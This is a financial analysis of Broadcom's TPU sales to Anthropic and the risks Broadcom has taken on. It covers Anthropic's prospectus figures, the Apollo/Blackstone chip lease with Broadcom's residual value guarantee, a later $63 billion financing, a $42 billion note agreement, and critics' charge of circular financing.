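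The further 10 gigawatts for 2028 are much less certain. Tan often says that Broadcom has "line of sight" to future sales, meaning that it expects them based on what customers have said about their plans, even if they haven't signed anything. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that Anthropic has arranged for more TPU capacity from Google between 2028 and 2031, at an estimated cost of $125 billion to $150 billion. Even if all that money went on hardware at the price of the earlier lease, it would buy only about 4 gigawatts, spread over several years. The real amount is probably smaller, because cloud rental also has to cover buildings and electricity. Most of the 10 gigawatts must therefore rest on agreements that the companies have not disclosed or not yet made.

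### What Anthropic is worth to Broadcom

Tom's Hardware reports that analysts at the bank Mizuho, led by Vijay Rakesh, expected Broadcom to record $21 billion of AI revenue from Anthropic in 2026 and $42 billion in 2027. They published these forecasts after Broadcom's March results call but before the April filing, which contained no dollar amounts that could confirm them.

The 2026 estimate of about $21 billion for 1 gigawatt equals the sum of Anthropic's two known orders. The 2027 estimate is $42 billion for 3.5 gigawatts, or $12 billion a gigawatt, which is at the top of Rasgon's range. A likely reason for the drop per gigawatt is that Broadcom sold Anthropic complete racks at first and will supply less of each system in 2027. The lease costs far more per gigawatt than either estimate because it covers whole systems, including parts on which Broadcom earns nothing.

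Mizuho's forecast may now be too low. At Rasgon's rate, 5 gigawatts would bring Broadcom $55 billion to $60 billion, about half of the AI revenue Broadcom forecasts for fiscal 2027. Google's own orders for that year are probably worth $30 billion to $40 billion at the same rate, so Tan's claim that Anthropic will overtake Google is plausible with either estimate. But if Google pays for 1.5 of the 5 gigawatts and Broadcom records those sales under Google, its revenue from the two customers could be close.

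### "Continued commercial success"

Broadcom wrote, unusually, that Anthropic's consumption of the 3.5 gigawatts depends on Anthropic's "continued commercial success". It set no revenue target or test date, and did not say who would decide whether Anthropic had succeeded.

Broadcom's wording better fits a warning to shareholders that a customer in trouble won't use everything it ordered, though the condition could also mean that Anthropic has a right to take less capacity if its business weakens. Broadcom described the wider capacity as "committed by Anthropic" and applied the condition only to consumption. Anthropic mentioned no condition in its own announcement that day, and its chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, called the agreement the company's largest compute commitment so far.

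Later disclosures also suggest that Anthropic cannot easily withdraw. KSL reports that certain defaults could make a substantial part of Anthropic's lease obligations due immediately, and that Anthropic might then be unable to use Broadcom's loan to pay them. Such terms would make little sense if weak sales released Anthropic from the lease. In April, the same month that Broadcom told shareholders about the condition, Anthropic also placed cash in a restricted account for Broadcom's benefit, evidently as a precaution by Broadcom.

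Google can tie $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). This seems to be a more precise safeguard than the one Broadcom's shareholders have, which is only a general phrase in the filing.

Even a binding contract would be of limited use to Broadcom if Anthropic ran out of money. Broadcom does have some protection that it lacks with other XPU customers, because Google and its cloud customers already run TPUs and could in principle take over Anthropic's. But they might not want several gigawatts of TPUs at once, especially if Anthropic had failed because demand for AI was falling.

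### Anthropic's revenue and cash

Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the prospectus for its stock-market listing, became public on 26 October. It lists revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026. An amended version added third-quarter revenue of $17.0 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, as Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*.

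Anthropic's revenue growth has slowed, however, from about 144% between the first and second quarters to 47% between the second and third. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) attributes the slowdown to a period when Anthropic's models did less well against their rivals, and thinks growth is likely to pick up in the fourth quarter.

Computing and infrastructure cost Anthropic $9.9 billion in the third quarter, or 58 cents for each dollar of revenue, up from 48 cents in the second. It went from an operating profit of $974 million to an operating loss of $567 million. It blamed the change mainly on $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a donation programme and $5.0 billion of computing capacity rented at short notice, which costs much more than capacity under its long contracts.

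That $5.0 billion is encouraging for Broadcom. Anthropic needed capacity badly enough to pay a premium for it, so it should have no trouble using the TPUs that arrive in 2027. Those TPUs may replace some of the expensive rentals.

The net loss for the first half looks far worse, at $80.7 billion, but it is a poor measure of Anthropic's ability to pay. Mowshowitz explains that the company's rising share value forced it to revalue notes that investors could convert into shares. The revaluation took no cash out of the company, and he puts its cash flow for the half-year at $3.9 billion.

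Anthropic held $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. Its initial public offering, priced at $83 per share, valued the company at $1.5 trillion (Oreskovic, 2026). The public sale closed on 20 November and raised about $91.6 billion before fees. A private sale to seven technology companies, including Broadcom, Google and Nvidia, raised another $26.0 billion before fees (Anthropic, 2026). With the September balance, the proceeds of the two sales bring the total to about $250 billion.

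### The bill for computing capacity

Early estimates of Anthropic's spending commitments varied widely because the October prospectus left the total blank and readers had to add up the contracts themselves. Forlini arrived at $542 billion to $567 billion. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, counted as much as $750 billion, including chip leases, and Mowshowitz estimated roughly $800 billion. On 2 November, Anthropic gave a total of $895.4 billion. Eight days later it raised this to $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). The table of obligations omits the extra TPU capacity that Anthropic expects to take from Google after 2027. Including it brings the total to more than $1 trillion.

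The TPU lease and Anthropic's minimum payments to Google Cloud together come to $246.5 billion, or about 27% of the $900.9 billion. Broadcom will not receive most of this. Google receives the cloud payments and spends some of them on chips. The owners of the leased hardware collect the rent, and Broadcom earns money when it sells them the equipment.

The timing of the payments matters more than the total. Anthropic owes $70.7 billion in the twelve months from 1 October 2026, nearly the same period as Broadcom's fiscal 2027. Anthropic's $250 billion would cover that more than three times over, so it can very probably afford the hardware in Broadcom's forecast for that year, even if it grows more slowly than expected. A late data centre or a shortage of parts is a bigger threat to Broadcom's sales that year.

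Anthropic needs to grow to meet its commitments beyond 2027. It expects to incur $451.6 billion of them by the end of 2030. Excluding the first year's $70.7 billion, that averages about $117 billion a year. Its revenue was running at $68 billion a year in the third quarter. If computing continued to take 58% of revenue, a level at which Anthropic roughly broke even, it would need revenue of about $200 billion a year, about triple the third-quarter rate, to support the contracts it has already signed.

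If Anthropic's revenue and non-computing costs instead stayed at their third-quarter levels until the end of 2030, it would have about $11 billion a quarter left for computing, or about $190 billion over the seventeen quarters. Together with its $250 billion, that would nearly cover the $451.6 billion, but Anthropic would have almost no cash left and about $450 billion still to pay after 2030. This rough estimate ignores taxes and interest and treats nearly all of the other costs as cash. But it suggests that if growth were slow, Anthropic would have several years to renegotiate or raise more money before it had to default.

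A fall in revenue would be more dangerous. Kahn reports that about 80% of Anthropic's first-half revenue came from businesses that pay according to use, and that many can cut back or leave with little or no notice. In June, Anthropic had only about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue that it had yet to earn. It has been trying to move large customers to multi-year contracts with fixed minimums in exchange for lower prices.

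Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that the company plans for this danger. According to EconoTimes, he told a conference in December 2025 that Anthropic bases its commitments on a low-growth scenario, near the tenth percentile of the outcomes it considers, which means it expects to do better about nine times in ten. The rule is sensible, but outsiders cannot check the scenario, and Anthropic has signed most of its largest contracts since he spoke. Its revenue has also just grown twelvefold in a year, which may make it hard to judge what a bad outcome would look like.

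### Amazon, Nvidia and the other suppliers

Besides TPUs, Anthropic uses Amazon's Trainium accelerator and runs Claude on GPUs from Nvidia and AMD. It calls Amazon its primary cloud provider and training partner. According to Forlini, Anthropic spent years developing software that assigns each job to a suitable chip across the different clouds.

The table combines figures from Sean, Forlini and KSL. Each yearly amount is a commitment divided by the number of years in its term, but the actual payments will start lower and rise as capacity arrives.

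| Supplier | Commitment | Period | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lease of TPUs | $125.2 billion | Five years | $25 billion |
| Google Cloud | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | $16.5 billion |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | May 2026 to 2029 | About $33 billion |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | $11 billion |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | $6.7 billion |

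SpaceX, which supplies capacity on Nvidia GPUs, could be the most expensive of these suppliers per year. Anthropic still needs Nvidia's chips as well as TPUs. But the SpaceX deals end sooner than the others, and Broadcom could then compete for that spending.

Anthropic can negotiate new orders from a stronger position because it uses several kinds of chip. If Broadcom raised its prices or delivered late, Anthropic could send more work to Trainium or to GPUs, though its engineers would have to adapt their software to get the same efficiency. It has much less flexibility with existing orders. If it spends less than the minimum at Google or Amazon, it must pay the difference. It can cancel Microsoft's capacity only if Microsoft breaks the contract or fails to deliver.

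If Anthropic's growth fell short, moving work away from one supplier would save it little, because it would still owe that supplier the minimum. The easiest way to save money would be to avoid signing new contracts. Tan's 10 gigawatts for 2028 are therefore at greater risk than the 3.5 gigawatts in the April filing.

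## The $35 billion lease of chips to Anthropic

On 9 June 2026 Broadcom announced a $35 billion deal that lets Anthropic rent more than a gigawatt of TPUs for five years. Apollo and Blackstone, two of the largest private investment firms, led the financing. Broadcom has promised to cover most of the lenders' losses if Anthropic stops paying.

This was the first deal of the AI XPV platform, a programme for financing the XPUs that AI labs use. Apollo (2026) set a target of more than 20 gigawatts through 2028, for labs including Anthropic and OpenAI. The platform is a plan for a series of deals and doesn't already hold the money for them. Apollo and Blackstone joined as its first anchor investors but announced an amount only for the first deal.

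### How the money moves

Apollo's structured-finance business, Atlas SP Partners, owns a special-purpose vehicle (SPV), a company that exists only to own the TPUs and borrow against them. Atlas put in $800 million, and investors lent the SPV $34.5 billion. The SPV buys racks of TPUs and networking equipment, then leases them to Anthropic. Broadcom receives its money around the time it delivers the hardware, while the lenders wait up to five years to be repaid from Anthropic's rent.

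On 8 June 2026, Broadcom arranged for Apollo to take over existing contracts to buy and lease the racks, according to Broadcom's *Form 10-Q* (2026), the quarterly report it signed the next day. Broadcom refers to the company leasing the racks only as a customer, but it is plainly Anthropic.

The SPV borrows in instalments because the racks cannot run until a data centre is ready for them. Investors therefore have to keep money available before it earns full interest. Some declined for that reason, according to 张's article *以担保换订单！博通敲定Anthropic 350亿美元芯片大单，“AI闭环”越滚越多？* on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn.

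According to *Apollo wraps up $35B debt to buy AI chips for Anthropic*, a Bloomberg story in Communications Today, the debt has three layers, or tranches. If money runs short, the SPV must repay the A1 and A2 notes before the B notes, and the SPV's owner is paid last.

| Source of money | Amount | Interest | Broadcom's support | Who provided it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 notes | $6 billion | 1 percentage point above US government bonds | Yes | Banks |
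| A2 notes | $24 billion | 5.75% | Yes | Institutional investors, including Athene |
| B notes | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | No | Not disclosed |
| Equity | $0.8 billion | None; the owner keeps what is left | No | Atlas SP Partners |

Athene is Apollo's insurance business and buys high-quality debt to match what it owes policyholders over many years. Apollo's businesses led the deal, own the SPV and hold some of its debt. About half of the debt went to other investors.

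Broadcom's support lowered the cost of the financing. Anthropic had never issued a bond, and The Next Web's *Broadcom seeks more than $60bn in debt to fund AI chips* puts its 2025 net loss at almost $42 billion. 张, citing the Financial Times, reports that some bidders could not see Anthropic's accounts before it filed to go public. With Broadcom's backing, the A notes received private credit ratings in the middle of the investment-grade range, and many insurers and pension funds need an investment-grade rating before they can buy.

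The difference between the interest rates on the A2 and B notes gives a rough upper limit on what this support is worth. If the SPV repays the $30 billion of A notes in equal monthly payments over five years, it will owe about $16 billion on average. An extra 2.75 percentage points on that would cost about $440 million a year, or $2.2 billion over the lease. The real saving is smaller, because part of the B notes' higher rate compensates their holders for being repaid after the A holders. Anthropic presumably gets most of the benefit through lower rent.

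Tan was still wary in March 2026 of using Broadcom's balance sheet to support a customer's borrowing, according to 张. But Nvidia was already using its own finances to speed up chip sales, and Broadcom risked falling behind. Broadcom asked Morgan Stanley for a financing structure that would help it sell chips without adding much debt. The bank then advised Broadcom, arranged the transaction and lent to some of the participating investors.

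### The residual value guarantee

Broadcom's promise is a residual value guarantee. According to Communications Today, if Anthropic fails to pay rent for a certain period, the SPV sells the chips and uses the proceeds to repay lenders. If the sale raises less than the SPV owes on the A1 and A2 notes, Broadcom pays the whole difference.

Suppose Anthropic stops paying when the SPV still owes $20 billion on the A notes, and the used chips sell for $8 billion. The A holders take the $8 billion, and Broadcom pays them the other $12 billion. The B holders lose everything the SPV still owed them, and Atlas loses its stake. If the chips sold for $22 billion instead, Broadcom would pay nothing and $2 billion would be left for the B holders.

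As an alternative to a sale, Broadcom can take over the lease, paying the rent itself and finding another user for the racks. This would make sense if renting them to another company would raise more than a forced sale.

The A notes add up to $30 billion, but Broadcom puts its maximum exposure at $29 billion. It does not explain the difference, but timing probably accounts for most of it. The exposure rises as racks go into service and falls as Anthropic pays rent, so Anthropic may repay some of the debt before the last racks arrive. If the racks arrived evenly over five months, Anthropic would have paid an average of two and a half months' rent per rack by the end, enough to repay about $1 billion. Rounding in the reported tranche sizes may also contribute.

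The $29 billion figure also suggests that Broadcom has guaranteed the money borrowed through the A notes rather than all of the rent. Broadcom's quarterly report describes a backstop for the customer's "lease obligations", which could mean the full rent. But repaying $34.5 billion with interest over five years would take about $40 billion of rent, so a guarantee of the full rent would have a much higher maximum.

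Broadcom disclosed the guarantee in its quarterly report but not in its announcement with Apollo and Blackstone. The guarantee is not on the 3 May balance sheet because Broadcom gave it five weeks after that date and reported it as a subsequent event. Chief financial officer Amie Thuener classes such guarantees as contingent liabilities, which means Broadcom owes money only if another event happens first.

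When a company gives a guarantee, US accounting rules generally require it to record the guarantee's fair value as a liability and to disclose in the footnotes the most it could have to pay. Fair value is roughly what another company would charge to take on the same risk. Judging by the interest rates on the notes, the fair value of the June guarantee is probably no more than a couple of billion dollars. An investor who looks only at Broadcom's reported debt, $66.7 billion in May, would therefore miss most of what Broadcom might have to pay. According to 张, one institutional investor in Broadcom's bonds told reporters that the biggest open question was how the guarantee would be treated on the balance sheet.

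Meta had already given lenders a similar guarantee for Hyperion, its data centre in Louisiana, in a $27.3 billion deal that Morgan Stanley also arranged. The Hyperion bonds traded in line with Meta's own debt. But Meta uses the data centre and can avoid a claim on its guarantee by continuing to pay, whereas Broadcom has no control over whether Anthropic pays. Data centre buildings also stay useful for much longer than chips.

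### What used TPUs would fetch

Used TPUs have no established market. For most of the past decade, Google kept nearly all of its TPUs in its own data centres and rented them out by the hour, so lenders have no record of resale prices. Communications Today, in writing about a deal secured on the chips, calls their long-term value "unknown".

The SPV initially owes $30 billion on equipment that cost up to $35.3 billion. If Anthropic defaulted immediately, the chips would have to sell for about 85% of their purchase price for Broadcom to owe nothing. That percentage falls as Anthropic pays rent, but the chips also lose value.

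The table compares the two for illustrative rates of decline. It assumes that the SPV spends all its money on equipment, receives everything on the first day and repays the A notes in equal monthly payments.

| Default after | Still owed on A notes | Resale price needed, as a share of cost | Broadcom pays if chips lose 30% of their value a year | Broadcom pays if chips lose 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
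| 1 year | $24.7 billion | 70% | Nothing | $7.0 billion |
| 2 years | $19.0 billion | 54% | $1.7 billion | $10.2 billion |
| 3 years | $13.0 billion | 37% | $0.9 billion | $8.6 billion |
| 4 years | $6.7 billion | 19% | Nothing | $4.5 billion |

If the chips lose 30% of their value a year, their value falls about as fast as the debt, and Broadcom never owes much. If they lose 50% a year, a default around the second year would cost Broadcom roughly $10 billion. The $12 billion shortfall in the earlier example corresponds to a default a little less than two years into the lease, after the chips have lost more than three-quarters of their value.

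The racks in this deal hold Ironwood chips. Google claims that its newer TPU 8i delivers up to 80% more inference per dollar, which suggests that Ironwood will lose much of its value early. To a buyer who could get the newer chip immediately and benefit fully from it, Ironwood would be worth only about 56% of its original price, less than the 70% it needs to fetch after one year.

However, buyers can't get the newer chip immediately. Tan says demand for fiscal 2027 exceeds what Broadcom can supply, and Anthropic has been paying extra for capacity at short notice. While the shortage lasts, a rack that already has a building and electricity could sell for far more than this comparison suggests. The risk is that the shortage ends during the lease, perhaps because suppliers catch up.

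The price also depends on who could use the racks. Google is the obvious buyer. According to 张, The Information reported that Google is guaranteeing Anthropic's leases at five data-centre sites. If some of the racks are at those sites, Google might prefer to take over the chips along with the rent on the building. A company that has written its software for Nvidia's GPUs would have to adapt it to use the racks, and would expect a discount.

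Because there would be few potential buyers, Google could offer a low price, and Broadcom would have little choice but to accept it or take over the lease. But Google relies on Broadcom for future TPUs and might not want to bargain too hard. Broadcom has not disclosed whether Google would have to approve a new user or keep supplying software for the racks.

Broadcom loses money only if Anthropic defaults and the chips sell badly. A collapse in demand for AI could cause both, so Broadcom has less protection than if the two were unrelated. Suppose there is a 10% chance that Anthropic defaults during the lease and a 20% chance that used TPUs are selling for very little. If these events are unrelated, the chance of both is 2%. If Anthropic would default only because demand for AI had collapsed, chip prices would be low in every default, and the chance of both would be 10%.

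The link is probably somewhere in between. Anthropic might fail because rivals had built better models, and those rivals would still need computing capacity. But selling more than a gigawatt of chips at once would lower their price even in a healthy market. Broadcom would also have to pay lenders just after losing the company it expects to be its largest XPU customer.

### Why Broadcom considers the risk low

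On the September call transcribed by StatementDog, Thuener described such guarantees as "modest" and low risk. She argued that experienced outside investors assess each deal independently, and that Broadcom does not provide the loans. She added that customers have already committed to the demand, that the AI labs are on a path to strong profits, and that the chips will hold their value.

Tan based his case on his estimate that Anthropic and OpenAI could bring in $30 billion of annual recurring revenue for each gigawatt. Anthropic's rent under the June deal works out at about $8 billion a year for slightly more than a gigawatt. If Tan is right, the revenue would cover the rent more than three times over, although Anthropic also has to pay for electricity, buildings and staff. It also uses some of its capacity to train new models, which brings in no revenue until later.

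Broadcom's strongest argument is that its exposure shrinks to zero as Anthropic repays the A notes. Anthropic has also become a safer lessee since June, having raised more than $115 billion by selling shares. Broadcom would probably lose billions of dollars on the lease only if a severe setback came fairly early.

The point about outside investors is weaker. Holders of the B notes and Atlas put $5.3 billion at risk on Anthropic and the chips. For the other $30 billion, lenders could rely on Broadcom's promise to make up losses, so their own research matters less, and their willingness to lend is at least as much a judgement on Broadcom as on Anthropic.

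The guarantee is also large relative to the sale it supports. If Mizuho's estimate of $21 billion in revenue from Anthropic for 2026 covers the racks in this deal, Broadcom has guaranteed up to $8 billion more than it will receive for them. The rest of the SPV's money presumably goes to other suppliers and perhaps Google.

Broadcom can afford this one guarantee, though. The $29 billion maximum exceeds the $24 billion in cash that Broadcom held at the end of the summer quarter, but a loss of $10 billion would be less than the $13.7 billion of free cash flow the company generated in that quarter. According to 张, the rating agency S&P judged the guarantee mildly negative for Broadcom's credit, and that seems about right for a single deal.

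### Financing 20 gigawatts

Tan's deployment plans for Anthropic and OpenAI add up to about 22 gigawatts for 2026 to 2028. The platform's target of more than 20 gigawatts would therefore cover nearly everything Broadcom expects to supply to the two companies.

Financing 20 gigawatts on the same terms as the first deal would require about $700 billion, with about $600 billion in A notes, $90 billion in B notes, and $16 billion from owners. For comparison, 张 reports that Morgan Stanley forecasts AI fundraising in US capital markets could pass $1 trillion by 2028.

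On Tan's schedule, Broadcom's exposure would reach about $500 billion at the end of 2028, because most of the capacity is due that year. It would stay below the full $600 billion because the labs would repay part of the early debt before the last racks arrived. That $500 billion is about nine years of Broadcom's free cash flow at the summer's rate. Broadcom could hardly describe a guarantee of that size as low risk, and lenders might doubt that it could pay. The labs would probably have to pay for more of the hardware themselves, or find lenders who would accept less support from Broadcom.

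Jack Adair, an analyst at Melius Research, raised this problem in September. He asked what the maximum risk from the guarantees was and whether $29 billion was a reasonable guide for each later gigawatt. Thuener confirmed that the figure still applied to the first deal, but she did not commit to an upper limit and declined to give a total or a typical amount for later deals. She said Broadcom would judge each deal separately and adapt the terms to the lab and the investors.

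The next guarantee came less than eight weeks later. Broadcom's *Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley Announce Landmark $63 Billion* (2026) describes a new SPV that will buy XPUs and networking equipment for Anthropic, with deliveries starting in 2027. Broadcom is guaranteeing an amount equal to the first-lien debt, which has first claim on the proceeds if the equipment is sold. Broadcom did not disclose the amount, but a Reuters story published by KSL, *Wall Street banks, Blackstone line up $63 billion*, puts it at about $43.5 billion.

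Broadcom's guarantee covers about 69% of the financing, compared with 85% in the June deal. If Anthropic defaulted straight after delivery, the chips would have to lose about 31% of their value before Broadcom owed anything, roughly twice as much as under the June deal. Blackstone is the only firm committed to the second-lien debt, which ranks lower and would absorb those first losses.

AiSeek's *Broadcom filing follows a $63 billion financing plan for Anthropic AI capacity* (2026) reports that Broadcom filed a notice with the regulator under Item 2.03 the day after the announcement. Companies must use this item to disclose significant new debts and off-balance-sheet obligations, so Broadcom had less freedom over what to disclose than in its April filing.

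The two guarantees total at most about $72.5 billion, or more than five quarters of Broadcom's free cash flow at the summer's rate. Broadcom's exposure should peak somewhat below that, because Anthropic is due to repay part of the June debt before the last of the new equipment arrives. KSL reports that Moody's, another rating agency, regards Broadcom as one of the strongest large technology companies but warned that its risk would increase if it made several such deals in a short period. Broadcom has now made two in less than five months. If the second deal costs as much per gigawatt as the first, the two together cover less than a fifth of the platform's planned capacity.

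## Broadcom's notes to Anthropic and the charge of circular financing

Broadcom has agreed to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion for rent on its TPUs. Anthropic would pay the rent with notes, which are promises to pay later with interest. Critics call such arrangements circular financing, in which a supplier funds its customer's purchases. Broadcom only guaranteed other investors' loans in the June lease, but under the notes it would be the lender.

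### The terms of the notes

Anthropic published the contract on 26 October as an exhibit to its prospectus. According to Rijo, it took effect on 31 March 2026, six days before Broadcom's April filing. An Anthropic subsidiary leases equipment from Broadcom and owes a fee every quarter. The notes can cover only those fees. Broadcom provides no cash, so Anthropic can't use the loan to pay staff or buy GPUs.

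The $42 billion is a maximum, and KSL reports that Anthropic did not expect to issue any notes before its public offering, which closed on 20 November. Deliveries under the April agreement start in 2027, so Anthropic probably owes nothing on the notes yet.

Anthropic may owe more in TPU rent than the $125.2 billion due under one lease. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, puts Anthropic's five-year TPU leases through Broadcom at about $161 billion. The difference of about $36 billion is close to the rent on the June lease, so the $161 billion probably includes both leases.

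The notes carry 9% interest a year, or 13% if Anthropic issues them during a "Breach Period". Anthropic adds each quarter's interest to the debt instead of paying it in cash. At 9% a year the debt grows by 2.25% a quarter, so $1 billion left unpaid for five years becomes $1 billion × 1.0225²⁰, or about $1.56 billion. At 13% it becomes about $1.90 billion. If Anthropic borrowed the full $42 billion at 9% in equal amounts over twenty quarters and repaid nothing, it would owe about $52 billion at the end.

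KSL also reports that the notes could convert into Anthropic shares. If the conversion price were $60 (an invented figure) and the shares were at their offering price of $83, Broadcom could convert a $1 billion note into shares worth about $1.38 billion. Anthropic blacked out several conversion prices in the exhibits, which makes the conversion right hard to value. Parekh reports that Anthropic took an $8.8 billion charge in the first half of 2026 because the value of its note purchase agreements changed. Some of that charge may relate to Amazon and Google, which have their own financing agreements with Anthropic.

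Broadcom is charging Anthropic 9% interest, a rate that reflects real risk. It is slightly above the 8.5% on the riskiest notes in the June lease, and well above the 4.3% Broadcom paid on five-year bonds it issued in January. Ignoring the value of conversion, the 4.7-point gap over Broadcom's own bonds would cover its expected losses if Anthropic had about a 4% chance of defaulting each year and Broadcom recovered nothing in a default.

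With about $250 billion in cash, Anthropic has little reason to borrow from Broadcom at 9% to put off its rent. It would be more likely to borrow if its cash ran low and other lenders charged more than 9%, which is when Broadcom would least want to lend. Broadcom has some protection, because Anthropic may have to add to the restricted cash it set aside in April.

### Revenue without cash

Unlike the June lease, the notes would delay cash payments to Broadcom. If Broadcom leases out equipment itself and accepts notes as rent, it must still pay TSMC and the memory makers in cash, but it may wait years to receive cash itself.

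Broadcom's reported revenue could look the same whether it sells the chips or leases them out. Under US accounting rules, a manufacturer that leases out its own product can often count the full value as a sale on the first day of the lease. The lease generally has to cover most of the product's useful life, and the customer has to be likely to pay. A five-year lease of AI chips could qualify. If it didn't, Broadcom would spread the revenue over the five years.

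Suppose Broadcom spends $5 billion making equipment and records $10 billion of revenue when it delivers. If an SPV buys the equipment, Broadcom ends up with $5 billion more cash than it started with. If Anthropic pays entirely in notes, Broadcom may report the same revenue and profit, but it has $5 billion less cash until Anthropic repays. Interest on the notes would count as other income, not AI semiconductor revenue.

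Shareholders can look for this by comparing Broadcom's profits with its cash flow, which has been strong so far. For the summer quarter, Broadcom (2026) reported $14.2 billion of cash from operations and free cash flow equal to 46% of revenue. At the start of May, customers owed it $10.8 billion, about 44 days of revenue. Broadcom sometimes sells unpaid customer bills to banks for immediate cash, but it sold $600 million of them in the spring quarter, down from $1.75 billion a year earlier. Any notes would probably start to affect the cash figures in fiscal 2027.

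### Thuener's statement in September

On the September results call, five months after Broadcom made its commitment to Anthropic, Thuener said that Broadcom was working with outside partners "rather than providing the direct financing ourselves".

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 31 March | The $42 billion note agreement takes effect |
| 6 April | Broadcom discloses Anthropic's 3.5-gigawatt order |
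| 8 June | Apollo takes over the first lease, with Broadcom's guarantee |
| 2 September | Thuener makes her statement |
| 1 October | Reuters reports the notes from a draft prospectus |
| 26 October | Anthropic publishes the contract, and Blackstone and three banks announce the $63 billion financing |

Thuener's statement was accurate about the deals Broadcom was arranging at the time. Twelve days earlier, *Broadcom seeks $60bn of debt for Anthropic's chips* (Dina, 2026) reported that Broadcom was in talks with Apollo and Blackstone. Broadcom had probably not lent Anthropic anything under the notes, and may never do so. KSL reports that Broadcom can name a financing partner, so outside money could fund the notes too.

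But Thuener left out Broadcom's promise to lend one customer up to $42 billion. The omission mattered because a shareholder who heard her would reasonably have concluded that Broadcom had not promised to lend to its customers. Still, her statement did not directly contradict the promise.

### The critics' case

In the late 1990s, equipment makers such as Lucent and Nortel lent heavily to new phone companies. When many of those companies failed, the equipment makers lost both the loans and the future orders. Broadcom could also lose both if Anthropic failed.

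A supplier that finances its customers can also report sales that would not have happened on ordinary terms. Cheap credit works like a discount, but the supplier still records the full price as revenue and bears the cost only if the customer defaults. Campbell and Pau's *Inside Broadcom's Bold Move to Boost Demand for Its Chips* described the June deal as a risky way to increase demand. If they are right, some of Broadcom's growth depends on taking more credit risk each year.

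Like the June guarantee, the October guarantee is large compared with the Broadcom sales it supports. At the June lease's price per gigawatt, $63 billion would buy a little under 2 gigawatts of equipment. At Rasgon's rate, Broadcom would receive about $20 billion to $24 billion, roughly half of the $43.5 billion it is guaranteeing. Broadcom is therefore taking a risk on other suppliers' revenue as well as its own.

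Broadcom also bought shares in Anthropic's $26 billion private sale in November, and Anthropic can spend the proceeds on Broadcom's chips.

Robert Leitao, a managing partner at Rothschild & Co, told Reuters that the financing is "quite a concentrated bet" on two companies earning enough revenue to support it. trend.at's *Broadcom leiht Anthropic Milliarden für Chip-Anmietung* (2026) puts Anthropic's share of Broadcom's AI revenue in 2027 at about a third. A third of the $115 billion forecast is about $38 billion, which matches 3.5 gigawatts at Rasgon's rate. The share would be half at 5 gigawatts, but a third is still a lot of revenue to depend on one borrower.

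Jay Goldberg, an analyst at Seaport Research, argues that Broadcom has to follow Nvidia. According to trend.at, Nvidia buys stakes in cloud companies and rents their unused capacity, and media reports say it has been negotiating a $250 billion guarantee for OpenAI. When rival suppliers all support the same few labs, a lab's order from one supplier is weaker evidence that the lab can pay the others.

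Critics can also cite Broadcom's own wording. In *Anthropic, the financing before the filing*, capefearadvisors points out that Broadcom had $29 billion at stake on demand it had described as dependent on Anthropic's "continued commercial success".

### Did the demand come first?

Tan replies that the money serves existing demand. The early orders support him, since Anthropic had ordered $21 billion of equipment by December 2025, before any known financing from Broadcom. When Broadcom (2026) announced the June lease, it presented the money as a way to carry out plans Anthropic had already made public.

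Anthropic's own customers also pay for far more of its computing than they used to. Parekh calculates that the company spent $2.51 on computing and infrastructure for each dollar of revenue in the first quarter of 2025, and 58 cents by the third quarter of 2026. By the end of June it had raised $141.1 billion in total and still held $131.7 billion, so Mowshowitz concluded that it had spent very little of its investors' money. Some of those investors are also its suppliers, but Anthropic was not relying on their money to cover its expenses.

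Tan's claim that demand came first is well supported for 2026 but unproven for the 2027 order. The note agreement took effect just before Broadcom disclosed that order's 3.5 gigawatts, so the companies probably negotiated the chips and the loan together. Anthropic may have wanted all of that capacity anyway, but it signed knowing that it could put off up to $42 billion of rent.

Financing can also be dangerous when the demand is real. Internet traffic kept growing after 2000, but many phone companies went bankrupt because they had borrowed too much to build networks for it. Tan has a good answer to the charge that Broadcom's revenue is artificial, but a weaker one to the charge that the company is taking on too much risk.

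Anthropic's use of the notes should help settle the dispute. If it pays its rent in cash through 2027 and 2028, the loan will look like insurance it didn't need. If it borrows heavily at 9%, either it will be short of cash, which would support the critics, or it will have found a use for the cash that it values more than avoiding the interest.

Another useful test is how much support lenders demand. So far they have wanted a larger company behind much of the debt. Broadcom has backed financing for the chips, and Epoch AI reports that Google has backed about $15.2 billion of data-centre loans. Broadcom guaranteed a smaller share of the October financing than of the June lease, a sign of growing confidence in Anthropic or in the resale value of its chips. A large deal with no guarantee, at a similar interest rate, would be much stronger evidence for Tan's position.

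Anthropic's revenue will provide further evidence once the new TPUs are running. If revenue grows roughly in line with capacity, Anthropic's customers are paying for the chips. If capacity triples and revenue hardly moves, supplier credit has probably led Anthropic to buy too much. The comparison will take several quarters, because Anthropic will use some of the TPUs to train models it has yet to sell.

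### Adding up Broadcom's exposure

Broadcom has made three large commitments that depend on Anthropic paying its rent.

| Commitment | Maximum | How it changes |
|---|---|---|
| June guarantee | $29 billion | Rises as racks go into service, then falls as Anthropic pays rent |
| October guarantee | About $43.5 billion | Rises with deliveries from 2027, then falls |
| Notes | $42 billion, plus interest | Rise only if Anthropic uses notes to pay rent |

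AiSeek rightly treats the $63 billion financing and the $42 billion loan as separate amounts. But adding the three maximums to get $114.5 billion overstates the risk, because they can't all be reached at the same time. The guaranteed debt shrinks as rent falls due and the lenders are repaid, while the notes grow only as rent falls due.

A more realistic, though rough, estimate is that Broadcom's exposure peaks in mid-2027 at about $70 billion if Anthropic pays all its rent in cash, with $43.5 billion from the October guarantee and about $27 billion from the June one. This assumes that the June racks are all running by the end of 2026, the equipment for the $125.2 billion lease arrives in mid-2027, and each loan takes five years to repay.

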